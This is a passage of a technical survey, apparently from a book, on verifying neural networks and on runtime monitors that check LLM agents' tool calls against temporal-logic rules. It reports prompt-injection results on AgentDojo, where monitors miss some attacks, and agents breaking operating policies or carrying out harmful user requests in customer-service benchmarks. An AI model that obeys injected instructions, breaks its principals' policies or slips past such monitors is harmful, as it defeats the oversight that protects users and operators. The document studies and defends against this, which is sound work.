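The proof times from 2017 are out of date. ACAS Xu has become one of the easier benchmarks in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of the seven tools answered all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

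Assuming the results list the properties in order, the tool nnenum needed less than 1.5 seconds per network for property 3, compared with an average of 11 minutes for Reluplex. The hardware was different, so not all of this gain comes from better algorithms. Under the same assumption, the network violates property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, found a counterexample in about 6 seconds, most of which was start-up time.

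The best tools now combine two techniques from the absolute-value example. They compute limits on each unit's output, layer by layer, and split into cases only where these limits are too loose to decide the question. Many process large numbers of cases at once on graphics processors.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Questions | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
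| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| Image classifiers (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |

These percentages depend heavily on the choice of questions. Some of the questions about VGGNet-16 allow only one pixel to change, whereas the transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks exclude questions that a simple method could answer. The image specifications are also weaker than the ACAS Xu properties. Nobody can define "pedestrian" as a condition on pixels, so a typical image specification only requires that small changes to a given image leave its label unchanged.

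Auditors also can't trust every "proved" verdict. One benchmark consists of 50 properties, each with a hidden counterexample. α,β-CROWN, whose developers designed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples, but NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of the properties as proved and CORA 18. Because of rounding, some counterexamples violate a property on one computer but not on another. VNN-COMP's organisers would eventually like to require proofs that an independent program can check.

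### The network and its environment

All ten ACAS Xu properties concern the network alone. "The aircraft never collide" is a property of the closed loop, in which the network's advice changes the aircraft's path and the new path changes the network's next inputs. To prove it, an auditor also needs a model of the aircraft, the pilot and the intruder.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 problems of this kind. One is VerticalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. It has nine networks with only 100 hidden units each. The specification requires the two aircraft to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten one-second steps:

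`G[1,10] (h > 100 ∨ h < −100)`

Here h is the intruder's altitude relative to the aircraft. At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below, and the aircraft is descending towards it at one of four speeds. The pilot follows the advice, but the acceleration can vary. After "do not descend", for example, the pilot may accelerate upwards at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

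The tool CORA checked this specification under two assumptions about the pilot, with the following results:

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot always chooses the middle acceleration | Pilot always chooses the worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

When the aircraft is initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, whether it meets the specification depends on how quickly the pilot accelerates upward. In one example, the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder and the network advises "do not descend" every second. If the pilot accelerates at 7g/24, the gap shrinks to 111 feet after one second and 103 after two, then starts to grow. At g/4, it shrinks to 111 feet, then just over 100, and then 98, which violates the specification. The network and the formula are the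 same in both cases, so an auditor told only that the specification was proved would have to ask what acceleration the proof assumes.

Even the description of such a model can contain mistakes. Sasaki and colleagues give the climb advisories in feet per second, but aviation usually uses feet per minute, and a climb of 1,500 feet per second would be faster than sound.

A closed-loop proof starts with the set of all possible initial situations. A verification program computes every action the network could choose in them and every situation that could follow, then repeats this for each step. It usually can't describe these sets exactly, so it makes them slightly too large, which keeps the proof valid but lets the error accumulate. In one problem, a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from another craft. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but the computed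 sets grew so much that it could neither prove nor disprove that the spacecraft stays below the limit.

### Searching for a violating run

When a proof is too difficult, an auditor can use falsification, which means searching for a run that breaks the specification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes falsification as effective at finding bugs but unable to guarantee that there are none.

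An efficient search needs to know how close a run came to a violation. Signal temporal logic provides this through a robustness score, which replaces "true" or "false" with a number:

- A condition such as `x ≥ c` has the score x − c.
- "Not" reverses the sign of the score.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger.
- `G[a,b]` takes the smallest score between times a and b, and `F[a,b]` takes the largest.

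A run satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative. A score of zero is a borderline case.

One of the problems in Sasaki and colleagues' report concerns a car that follows another. When the car in front suddenly brakes, the following car must keep a safe distance for five seconds:

`G[0,5] (gap − 10 − 1.4 · speed ≥ 0)`

At the start, the gap is between 79 and 100 metres and the speed is about 30 metres per second, so the margin is between 27 and 48 metres. A run's score is its smallest margin in metres, so a run that falls at most 1 metre short scores −1. The search program simulates a run, scores it, changes the starting positions and speeds slightly, and keeps the changes that lower the score. If the score were only "true" or "false", all safe runs would score the same, and the program couldn't select the changes that bring a run closer to a violation.

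The search can still miss a violation. It may get stuck at a run that no small change makes worse, even though a very different starting point would lead to a crash. The score can also steer the search wrongly when a specification combines different units. If one condition has a margin of 20 metres and another 2 degrees, the score for "and" is the smaller number, 2, although the car may be much closer to breaking the distance rule. Auditors therefore have to rescale the conditions first.

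Treating an unsuccessful search as a proof is risky, as results from VNN-COMP show. SobolBox, one of the competing tools, samples inputs and looks for extreme outputs without examining the network's internal structure. One benchmark had 100 small networks built from 3-SAT formulas, and 50 of the networks had a counterexample. SobolBox found only 10 of these counterexamples and gave 33 incorrect answers.

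In closed-loop problems, auditors can combine search and proof. CORA usually simulates random runs first. If one violates the specification, CORA recomputes that run with sets instead of single numbers, because simulations contain small numerical errors. It confirmed violations by an aircraft controller and a pendulum controller this way in about 6 seconds each. If it finds no violation, it attempts a proof, which took 3 seconds for the car-following problem.

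### Shields

Engineers can put a small program between a neural network and its environment to block unsafe actions, so they don't have to show that the network itself always acts safely. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues showed how to build such a program, which they call a shield, from a safety specification in temporal logic and an abstract model of the environment. The model can leave out most details, but it must include everything that could lead to a violation.

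Suppose that a network opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre water tank, similar to an example in their paper. The specification has two rules. The level must stay between 1 and 99 litres, and after each switch the valve must keep its new position for three steps. In the model, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres per step while the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre while it is closed. The construction then works as follows:

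1. Translate the rule about the valve into a DFA. Apart from violations, it needs six states, for an open or closed valve that has been in position for one, two, or at least three steps.
2. Combine these states with the 99 permitted levels, which gives 594 combinations.
3. Mark a combination as unsafe if, for every possible action, the model allows an outcome that breaks a rule or leads to another unsafe combination. Repeat this until there is nothing left to mark.
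4. During operation, permit an action only if none of its outcomes in the model breaks a rule or leads to an unsafe combination.

This is the same kind of game that synthesis programs solve, but the shield only has to rule out unsafe actions, and the network chooses among the rest. At 94 litres, for example, the shield blocks the network from opening the valve, because the valve would have to stay open for three steps and the level could rise by 6 litres to 100. A filter that checked only the next step would allow the valve to open.

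A shield can either give the network a list of permitted actions or let it choose an action and replace that action if it is forbidden. Both versions also work during training, when the network still makes many mistakes. The shield never examines the network's weights, so the network can be any size. The size of the game depends on the specification and the model, and each additional rule can multiply it.

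The guarantee holds only if the model covers everything the environment can do. Suppose the inlet raises the level by 3 litres per step, more than the model assumes. The shield lets the network open the valve at 93 litres because the model predicts at most 99. After two steps the level has already reached 99. Closing the valve would break the rule about switching, and leaving it open would make the tank overflow, so the shield has no permitted action left. A shield for VerticalCAS could fail in the same way if pilots responded more gently than its model assumed.

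A model that allows too many behaviours causes the opposite problem. If the level could also fall by 1 litre per step while the valve was open, the tank could run empty whatever the network did, so no shield could guarantee that the specification was met.

Later methods need less complete knowledge of the environment, but they guarantee less. Nils Jansen and colleagues (2020) use a probabilistic model and block actions that are much riskier than the safest one available. Masaki Waga and colleagues (2022) learn the model from observed runs while the controller trains, so the shield can't reliably prevent dangers that haven't yet appeared in those runs. Steven Carr and colleagues (2023) construct shields for agents that can't observe the full state of their environment, but these shields still require a model.

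### Specification length and the cost of checking

An auditor can tell very little about how long a proof will take from the length of the specification. In an experiment on an ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues checked whether small changes to the inputs could alter the advisory. For one situation, they proved in 6 seconds that changes of up to 0.01 could not. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours. The two specifications differ only in this number, but larger changes allow more units to switch between active and inactive, so the program has more cases to consider.

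A network's internal structure also affects how difficult verification is. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. VNN-COMP used it on networks from ACAS Xu and three other benchmarks. The verifier nnenum had solved every question about the original ACAS Xu networks but solved only 11% of this mixed set, while α,β-CROWN solved 78%. The competition's 3-SAT networks are difficult for a similar reason. Their specification is just two conditions on the outputs, and the largest network has 35,000 parameters, but nnenum solved only 44 of the 100 questions.

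The training method can also make proofs much easier. Sasaki and colleagues compare two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal. Both have two hidden layers of 64 units and the same specification. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but only 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of possible inputs instead of single points. Developers therefore need to know before training whether an audit will require a proof.

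## What can specifications catch when the controller is a language-model agent?

The ACAS Xu properties could describe a situation as a few ranges of numbers. A language model reads text, and nobody can define "the customer is asking about someone else's order" as a range of inputs. Language models also tend to be far larger than the networks verification programs can handle.

Auditors of language-model agents therefore check what the agent does instead of what its network computes. Apart from the text it sends to people, an agent affects the world only through tool calls. A call is much easier to specify than text because it consists of a tool name and named arguments. The calls of one session, in order, form a trace. Checking recorded traces proves nothing about other sessions. But if every call passes through a monitor that blocks forbidden calls before they run, the monitor can guarantee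 that the agent follows a safety rule, as a shield does.

### From a tool call to truth values

Suppose an agent that has already issued one refund proposes this call:

`issue_refund(order = "A17", account = "4417", amount = 35)`

Before any rule applies, the monitor turns the call into truth values. With ContrAgent's predicates, the result could look like this:

| Predicate | Meaning | Source of the value | Value |
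|---|---|---|---|
| `Call(issue_refund)` | the agent calls this tool | tool name | true |
| `Num(issue_refund, amount) ≤ 42` | the amount is at most $42 | argument | true |
| `Match(account, caller_account)` | the money goes to the caller's account | argument and a stored fact | false |
| `Cnt(issue_refund) ≤ 2` | at most two refunds so far | counter | true |
| `OutHas(issue_refund, "success")` | the tool reports success | the tool's result | not yet known |

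ContrAgent treats each agent action as one step of the trace and adds the tool's result to the same step when it arrives. "Next" therefore refers to the agent's next action, not to the tool's reply. If a result breaks a rule, the monitor can withhold it from the agent but can't undo what the tool has already done.

The counter stays outside the automaton, which reads only whether the count is within the limit. An automaton that tracked the count itself would need a state for every possible value, and a running total without an upper limit would need infinitely many. Because the counter is outside, the verdict depends on the software that updates it and reports the calls, and Xiao and colleagues don't address attacks on that software.

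### Contracts and their checkers

Each rule in ContrAgent is a contract made of two LTLf formulas: an assumption about what the agent's environment must provide, and a guarantee of what the agent must do in return. The environment includes the user's messages, tool results, permissions and the actions of other agents. For example, a contract may assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data and guarantee that refunds stay within the authorised limit. If the service breaks the assumption, the monitor reports a fault in the environment instead of a violation by the agent.

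ContrAgent runs a separate checker for every contract, so each report identifies the contract, the action and whether the assumption or the guarantee failed. In theory, a checker consists of two DFAs. In practice, ContrAgent doesn't build them. In place of each DFA, it stores a formula for what the rest of the session must satisfy and rewrites this formula after every action. For "no refund before approval", `(¬refund U approve) ∨ G ¬refund`, there are three possibilities:

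| The agent's action | Formula for the rest of the session |
|---|---|
| neither event | the same formula again |
| an approval | true |
| a refund without approval | false |

These three results correspond to the DFA's states *waiting*, *cleared* and *breach*. ContrAgent builds only the formulas that a session reaches, and the work for each action doesn't grow with the session's length.

Rewriting can detect a violation late, however. Take a contract that requires a refund at some point but forbids refunds once the case is closed:

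`F refund ∧ G (close → G ¬refund)`

If the agent closes the case first, the remaining formula contains both `F refund` and `G ¬refund`, which no continuation can satisfy together. But the checker reports a violation only when it has simplified the formula to "false", and basic simplification rules may not get that far. With a complete DFA, the checker would detect the violation immediately.

When a call breaks a contract, ContrAgent can block it, replace it with a safe alternative or refer it to a person. It also sends the agent an explanation, such as "call check_policy first", so the agent can try again.

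ContrAgent's test for conflicts within a library covers both assumptions and guarantees, and it includes basic arithmetic, for instance that a count cannot be both at most 5 and above 7. When ContrAgent lists conflicting sets of contracts, it leaves out sets whose assumptions contradict one another, because those contracts never apply together. An example is a contract for verified customers and one for unverified customers.

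### Operating procedures in SOPBench

SOPBench is a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking, healthcare and hotels. Each area has a written operating procedure, which permits some tasks and forbids others. Xiao and colleagues measured "success", the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety", the share of forbidden tasks that were blocked. Their agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and attempted 40 tasks per area in each of three trials.

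| Method | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The prompt and the judge prevented most forbidden actions, but they also stopped many permitted ones. The difference grew with the number of rules in the procedure. In this table, each cell gives success first and safety second, in per cent:

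| Rules that apply to the task | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–9 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 93 / 79 | 82 / 44 | 84 / 29 | 90 / 10 | 100 / 0 |
| Procedure in the prompt | 87 / 100 | 62 / 98 | 73 / 83 | 48 / 90 | 18 / 84 |
| Second model judges each call | 68 / 100 | 26 / 98 | 12 / 100 | 12 / 100 | 6 / 96 |
| ContrAgent | 78 / 100 | 77 / 100 | 86 / 100 | 83 / 92 | 100 / 100 |

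With one or two rules, the prompt was as safe as the contracts, and the agent completed more permitted tasks. With ten or more rules, the prompted agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks. These percentages are rough, because dividing 280 tasks among five groups and two kinds of task leaves an average of 28 for each combination.

The test also suits contracts unusually well because SOPBench supplies its procedures as structured trees of conditions, and Xiao and colleagues compiled their contracts from those trees. With a company's policy document, someone would first have to work out what the conditions are.

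Gemini 2.5 Flash is now an old model, and newer ones may follow long procedures better. Model quality clearly matters for prompting, since safety with the prompt fell from 94% to 45% when Xiao and colleagues switched to the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With the contracts, safety stayed at 98%, although success fell from 90% to 68%. ContrAgent was originally based on open-source software from Sponsio Labs, and two of the paper's three authors list an affiliation with that company, so an independent replication would be valuable.

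### Violations that the contracts missed

Xiao and colleagues also ran the SOPBench contracts on recorded sessions from 23 models. The contracts caught about 75% of the 5,435 unsafe sessions. They wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe sessions for 19 of the models, and at most 4.5% for the other four.

To find out why the monitor missed a quarter of the unsafe sessions, the paper replaced the most influential predicate, whether the requested action had succeeded, with its correct value. This raised the share of unsafe sessions detected only from 75.1% to 75.4%. The paper concludes that the monitor had read the calls correctly and that the library lacked the rules needed to catch the missed sessions.

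The contracts caught only 55% of 95 unsafe recorded sessions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in the live test. This is hard to reconcile with the 98% safety in that test, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 98% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of all violations that such a library will catch.

The AgentDojo benchmark tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. ContrAgent's contracts block a call with side effects if its target came from a tool's output, was never mentioned by the user, and isn't one of the task's legitimate targets. In recorded sessions from 22 models, the contracts reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%.

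Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others changed what it told the user. In the remaining 18%, the agent made a harmful call whose arguments were all legitimate values. Rules about tool calls can't catch a misleading answer, and rules about the meaning of a text are hard to write in any formal language.

### Successful sessions that broke the rules

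Many benchmarks judge an agent by the final result. τ²-bench, which simulates customer service in retail, airlines and telecommunications, checks whether the database is correct at the end. An agent can pass this test even if it changed an order without permission, as long as the change was correct.

Xiao and colleagues examined 4,464 recorded sessions from four models. Their library covers 37 rules from the benchmark's policies, all of which they could decide from the names, arguments and order of the tool calls. They left out rules that depend on facts in the database. Each model had attempted each task four times. In the following table, the first number is the percentage of tasks with the correct result in all four attempts, and the second is the percentage that also had no violations in any attempt:

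| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 59.6 → 0.0 | 36.0 → 0.0 | 25.4 → 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6 → 46.5 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 19.3 → 12.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 38.6 → 13.2 | 26.0 → 14.0 | 17.5 → 2.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.6 → 41.2 | 38.0 → 30.0 | 26.3 → 12.3 |

A single rule caused Claude 3.7's zeros. All three policies forbid the agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn, and between 97% and 99% of Claude 3.7's successful sessions broke this rule. Without it, the percentage of tasks with no violations rises to 59% in retail, 26% in airlines and 19% in telecommunications. In retail, a rule about how the agent formats its turns caused almost the entire drop.

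Other violations could matter more to customers. In 46% of its successful telecommunications sessions, o4-mini took an action before looking up the customer's data usage. A simple count of violations gives this the same weight as a message sent in the wrong turn.

All four models are old, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current agents break rules. They still show how much a test can miss when it checks only results.

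### One rule in four languages

Several other systems monitor tool calls with different specification languages. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks calls while the language model is producing them. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) monitors agents that use "skills", third-party packages of instructions, scripts and tools.

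In AgentSpec, "no refund before approval" could be written as:

```
rule @refund_needs_approval
trigger refund
check !approved_earlier
enforce stop
end
```

The check describes the violation, so AgentSpec stops the agent if `approved_earlier` is false. The rule is easy to read, but the language has no operators for time, so someone has to write `approved_earlier` as a Python function that contains all the logic about earlier steps. An auditor who reads only the five lines can't tell whether the function looks for an approval of this refund or of any refund.

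ContrAgent expresses the order of events in the formula itself:

`(¬Call(refund) U Call(approve)) ∨ G ¬Call(refund)`

However, an approval for order A17 also permits a refund for order B20. ContrAgent can compare an argument with a stored fact, such as the caller's account number, but its formulas have no variable that stands for "the same order".

VIGIL and Agent-C both have such variables:

`prec(a ∈ {refund} ∧ order = x, a ∈ {approve} ∧ order = x)`

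`Before(refund(order = o₁), True, approve(order = o₂), o₁ == o₂)`

The first version, in VIGIL, requires every refund to have an earlier approval with the same order number *x*. The Agent-C version is equivalent, and its `True` means that the rule applies to refunds for all orders. Both versions allow two refunds for an order that was approved once.

This is the same kind of rule as the approval-code rule, whose DFA grows doubly exponentially with the length of the code. VIGIL and Agent-C record the calls as they happen and compare the new order number with those already in the record, instead of building a DFA that handles every possible set of order numbers.

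**Future obligations.** ContrAgent, VIGIL and Agent-C can all require a later event, such as a confirmation after every refund. In Agent-C, such a rule can specify the later call's arguments but not its output, so it can require the agent to send a confirmation but can't require that the confirmation be sent successfully. AgentSpec can trigger a rule at the end of a task, and that rule could use a Python function to check whether the confirmation is missing.

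Agent-C can also consult the tools' data. One of its rules allows a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card. The session may never have mentioned the original payment method, so Agent-C looks it up in the order database. It assumes that no other program changes the data in the meantime.

Li and colleagues contrast languages for agents with Cedar, a language for access permissions. A Cedar policy determines whether someone may perform an action on a resource, given their attributes. It applies to one request at a time and can't itself refer to earlier events in a session.

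### How the verdicts are computed, and at what cost

VIGIL and Agent-C both use Z3, a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT solver determines whether a logical formula about things like numbers and text can be true.

VIGIL gives the solver the recorded events and one rule at a time. If the events contradict the rule, the session has broken it, and the solver identifies the call responsible. Agent-C gives the solver the whole specification and the trace so far, including the proposed call, to check whether any continuation could satisfy every rule. It can therefore detect conflicts between rules that separate checkers miss. It accepts a call only if the solver finds that such a continuation exists, so it also rejects the call if the solver runs out of time.

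| System | Order of events | Values from different calls | Verdict | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | inside Python functions | inside Python functions | runs the functions when a trigger occurs | "milliseconds" |
| ContrAgent | temporal formula | only through stored facts and counters | rewrites two formulas per contract, one for the assumption and one for the guarantee | median of 0.1 to 0.6 ms per call on three benchmarks |
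| VIGIL | six fixed patterns, or a general temporal formula | variables | SMT solver, one rule at a time | 0.27 s per session for the check, 4.38 s in total |
| Agent-C | five fixed predicates, which can be combined | variables, outputs and tool data | SMT solver, all rules together | 480 s per task, against 333 s without it |

These times cover different work. Most of VIGIL's time is spent using a language model to translate the skill's instructions into rules, and a company could do this once and save the rules. Agent-C's time is for an entire customer-service task with the model Qwen3-32B, including the time the model takes to generate new calls after Agent-C rejects one.

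Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with AgentSpec on 152 recorded sessions, 72 of which contained violations. VIGIL found 69 of these and raised 8 false alarms, while AgentSpec found 34 and raised 12. A language model that judged the full recordings found 48 and raised 5 false alarms. On two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation, AgentSpec did almost as well as VIGIL.

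Two choices in this comparison favoured VIGIL. Li and colleagues kept a session as a violation only if they could point to the responsible events in the trace. They also wrote AgentSpec rules that did not use earlier calls, although AgentSpec's Python functions can receive the whole history.

Kamath and colleagues report that agents with Agent-C complied with the policy in 100% of tasks, largely because Agent-C blocks every call that breaks its rules. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 93% of ordinary retail tasks and 70% of airline tasks. In 17 retail tasks in which a user tried to get the agent to break the policy, it complied with the policy in only four and carried out the harmful request in five. Adding Agent-C also slightly increased the share of ordinary retail tasks that it completed in compliance with the policy, from 77% to 80%.

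In AgentSpec's own evaluation, Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run code for 422 of them. Their rules flagged 333 of these programs, but the researchers inspected them, judged 58 harmless and let those run. For a simulated household robot, the rules prevented all the hazardous tasks in the test, but the share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell from 59% to 54%. The researchers wrote these rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, so the results don't show how well such rules catch dangers that nobody has described.

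### Would another auditor get the same result?

Xiao and colleagues emphasise that their verdicts are deterministic. The same trace, contracts and predicates always produce the same verdict, whereas a language model acting as a judge may give different verdicts on different runs. This helps when a company disputes an audit, because both sides can run the check again. But a second auditor who started from the policy document, rather than from the existing contracts and predicates, could still get a very different result.

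The choice of rules alone can decide the outcome of an audit. Claude 3.7 completes 0% of retail tasks reliably and without violations if the auditor includes the rule about writing and calling a tool in the same turn, but 59% if the auditor leaves that rule out as unimportant. Both calculations are perfectly repeatable. An audit report should list violations by rule so that readers can see which rules determine the total.

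The predicates involve judgement too. One AgentSpec rule asks the user to inspect a program before it runs if the program prints content from "untrusted" websites. The rule's Python function counts a site as untrusted if it isn't on a particular list, and another auditor might use a different list. In one of VIGIL's false alarms, a skill restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the language model left out "bulk" when it drafted the rule, so VIGIL flagged a change to a single appointment.

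VIGIL's language model can use only tool names, arguments and values from the session being examined when it drafts rules, so the same instructions can produce different rules for different sessions. To compare results across sessions, an auditor has to save the drafted rules and check whether they stayed the same.

The record may also be incomplete. In one session, a skill required the agent to check an archive's integrity before deleting the original file, but the agent ran a script that created the archive and immediately deleted the file. VIGIL missed the violation because the trace contained only the call to the script, and rerunning VIGIL on the same trace would not reveal it.

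Agent-C's lookups raise a similar problem for later audits. If an auditor repeats a check a month later, the customer's payment method may have changed, and the same call may now appear to break the rule. Agent-C's trace format includes the values Agent-C looked up just before each call. The auditor has to check the call against those stored values, and needs other evidence that they were correct at the time.

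## How much behaviour can a neural network encode in the same space?

Monitors for tool calls don't examine the network itself. An auditor who wants to know what a language model would do after every possible history has to ask how much behaviour its weights can encode. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, can describe some sets of traces in exponentially less space than LTL and doubly exponentially less space than finite automata.

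To compare a network with a formula, we can treat the network as a description of a set of traces. The network takes a trace as input and outputs yes or no. "Yes" could mean that the trace is allowed, or that an agent with this history would issue a refund.

### Unique-hard-attention transformers

A transformer represents each step of a trace by a list of numbers, called a vector, and updates these vectors layer by layer. Bergsträßer and colleagues use a simplified version, the unique-hard-attention transformer (UHAT), which has two kinds of layers:

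- An *attention layer* gives each step access to one other step. It computes a score for every permitted pair of steps by multiplying and adding numbers from their vectors. For each step, it finds the partner with the highest score and combines the two vectors through weighted sums.
- A *ReLU layer* replaces one of the numbers in each vector with 0 if it is negative.

A mask can restrict attention to earlier or later steps. If several steps tie for the highest score, the layer selects either the first or the last of them, depending on its design. For example, an attention layer that is restricted to earlier steps and selects the last of the tied steps can retrieve the most recent earlier approval. After the final layer, the UHAT computes a weighted sum of the last step's numbers and accepts the trace if the sum is positive.

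Deployed language models instead use softmax attention, which averages over all permitted steps and gives more weight to those with higher scores. The theorems also hold at fixed precision, where the number of bits per value doesn't grow with the length of the trace.

The approval-code rule, for which a DFA needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) states, shows why attention saves so much space. A UHAT can compare the agent's n-bit code with all the issued codes at once. For two bits b and c, the expression

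`b·c + (1 − b)·(1 − c)`

is 1 if they agree and 0 if they differ. Adding this up over all n positions gives a score of n exactly when the two codes are the same. The network needs only a few numbers per bit to compute this score, however many codes the supervisor has issued.

### A four-bit counter

The main proof starts with a network that accepts only inputs of this form (the spaces are just for readability):

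`0000 a # 0001 b # 0010 c # … # 1111 b #`

Each block contains a four-bit number, a letter and a marker. The numbers have to count from 0 to 15, and neighbouring letters have to be one of the pairs ab, ba, bc and cb. The network checks this as follows:

1. One layer copies the most recent earlier bit to every step. The next layer goes to the same earlier bit and copies what the previous layer stored there, which is the bit before it. After four such layers, each marker holds all four bits of its own block.
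2. Each marker retrieves the vector of the most recent earlier marker, which holds the previous block's four bits.
3. The network checks that the number rose by one. This is the case if any 1s at the right-hand end became 0s, the 0 in front of them became a 1, and the other bits stayed the same. From 0111 to 1000, for example, three 1s became 0s and the 0 in front became a 1.
4. Each letter retrieves the previous letter, and the network checks whether the pair is permitted.
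5. The last marker searches for an earlier marker at which a check failed. The network also checks that the first number is 0000 and the last is 1111.

With n bits instead of four, the comparison has n cases of n bits each, so the network grows only polynomially, while the shortest input it accepts has 2ⁿ blocks. An LTL formula can also force a trace to be exponentially long, so this counter alone doesn't separate the two languages.

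### Stacking the rows

We can treat these 2ⁿ blocks as one row of a grid, where each block's number is its column and its letter is the cell's content. After the last column, the input continues with column 0 of the next row.

The network can now retrieve two neighbours of each cell. The cell to the left is in the preceding block. The cell above is in the most recent earlier block with the same column number, which attention finds by counting agreeing bits, as with the approval codes. A network of polynomial size can therefore enforce rules about neighbouring cells in a grid with exponentially many columns and any number of rows. Such a grid is called a tiling because its cells are like square tiles whose touching edges must match.

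Bergsträßer and colleagues fill the grid with the run of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. Each row contains the machine's memory at one moment, and the machine counts through all numbers with 2ⁿ bits. The idea is easier to see if the rows contain just the numbers themselves, with the lowest bit on the left. For n = 2, the grid has four columns:

| Row | Column 00 | Column 01 | Column 10 | Column 11 |
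|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A cell's bit must change from one row to the next exactly when the cell is in the first column or the bit to its left changes from 1 to 0 between the same two rows. The network can check this with the two retrievals. If it also requires the first row to contain only 0s and the last row only 1s, the shortest accepted input has 2^(2ⁿ) rows, each with 2ⁿ blocks of n + 2 symbols.

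| n | Columns | Rows | Symbols in the shortest accepted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 10,240 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 6,291,456 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 | about 962 billion |

An LTL formula can't express the vertical comparison as compactly, because it refers to only one step at a time. In the approval-code rule, it could compare two codes only because the refund marker appeared just once and so gave it a fixed position to refer to. Here every column number recurs in every row, so a column number doesn't pick out a single position.

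### How the gaps follow

The length of the shortest accepted input is enough to prove all the gaps.

If an automaton accepts any trace, it accepts one that visits no state twice, so its shortest accepted trace has fewer steps than the automaton has states. An automaton for the grid, whether an NFA or a DFA, therefore needs more than 2^(2ⁿ) states. The network's size is polynomial in n, so the gap is doubly exponential.

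An LTL formula of length m has an equivalent NFA with at most 2^(c·m) states, for some constant c, so its shortest satisfying trace is shorter than 2^(c·m). For the grid, 2^(c·m) must exceed 2^(2ⁿ), so m must exceed 2ⁿ/c, which grows exponentially with n.

A recurrent neural network reads a trace one step at a time and updates a fixed list of numbers. If it stores D numbers with k bits each, it behaves like an automaton with at most 2^(k·D) states. It needs more than 2ⁿ bits of memory to recognise the grid. Bergsträßer and colleagues count every bit of precision towards the network's size, so storing a large memory in a few extremely precise numbers doesn't make the network smaller. The result also covers state-space models such as Mamba, which are recurrent networks of a particular form.

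A recurrent network of practical size, with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, has 65,536 bits, so this argument doesn't exclude it until n = 16. The comparison also counts only the size of the description. While running, a transformer can access the whole input, but a recurrent network has only its fixed memory.

The same difference matters in more ordinary tasks. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) cites a proof that any recurrent model needs memory proportional to the length of the input to recall exactly which value appeared with a given key. Finding the approval for a given order number is one such task. The paper also cites a result that two-layer transformers can copy strings of exponential length, which models with a fixed memory cannot do.

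### Translations between transformers and formulas

These gaps concern one family of trace sets. Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove limits that hold for every formula and every UHAT.

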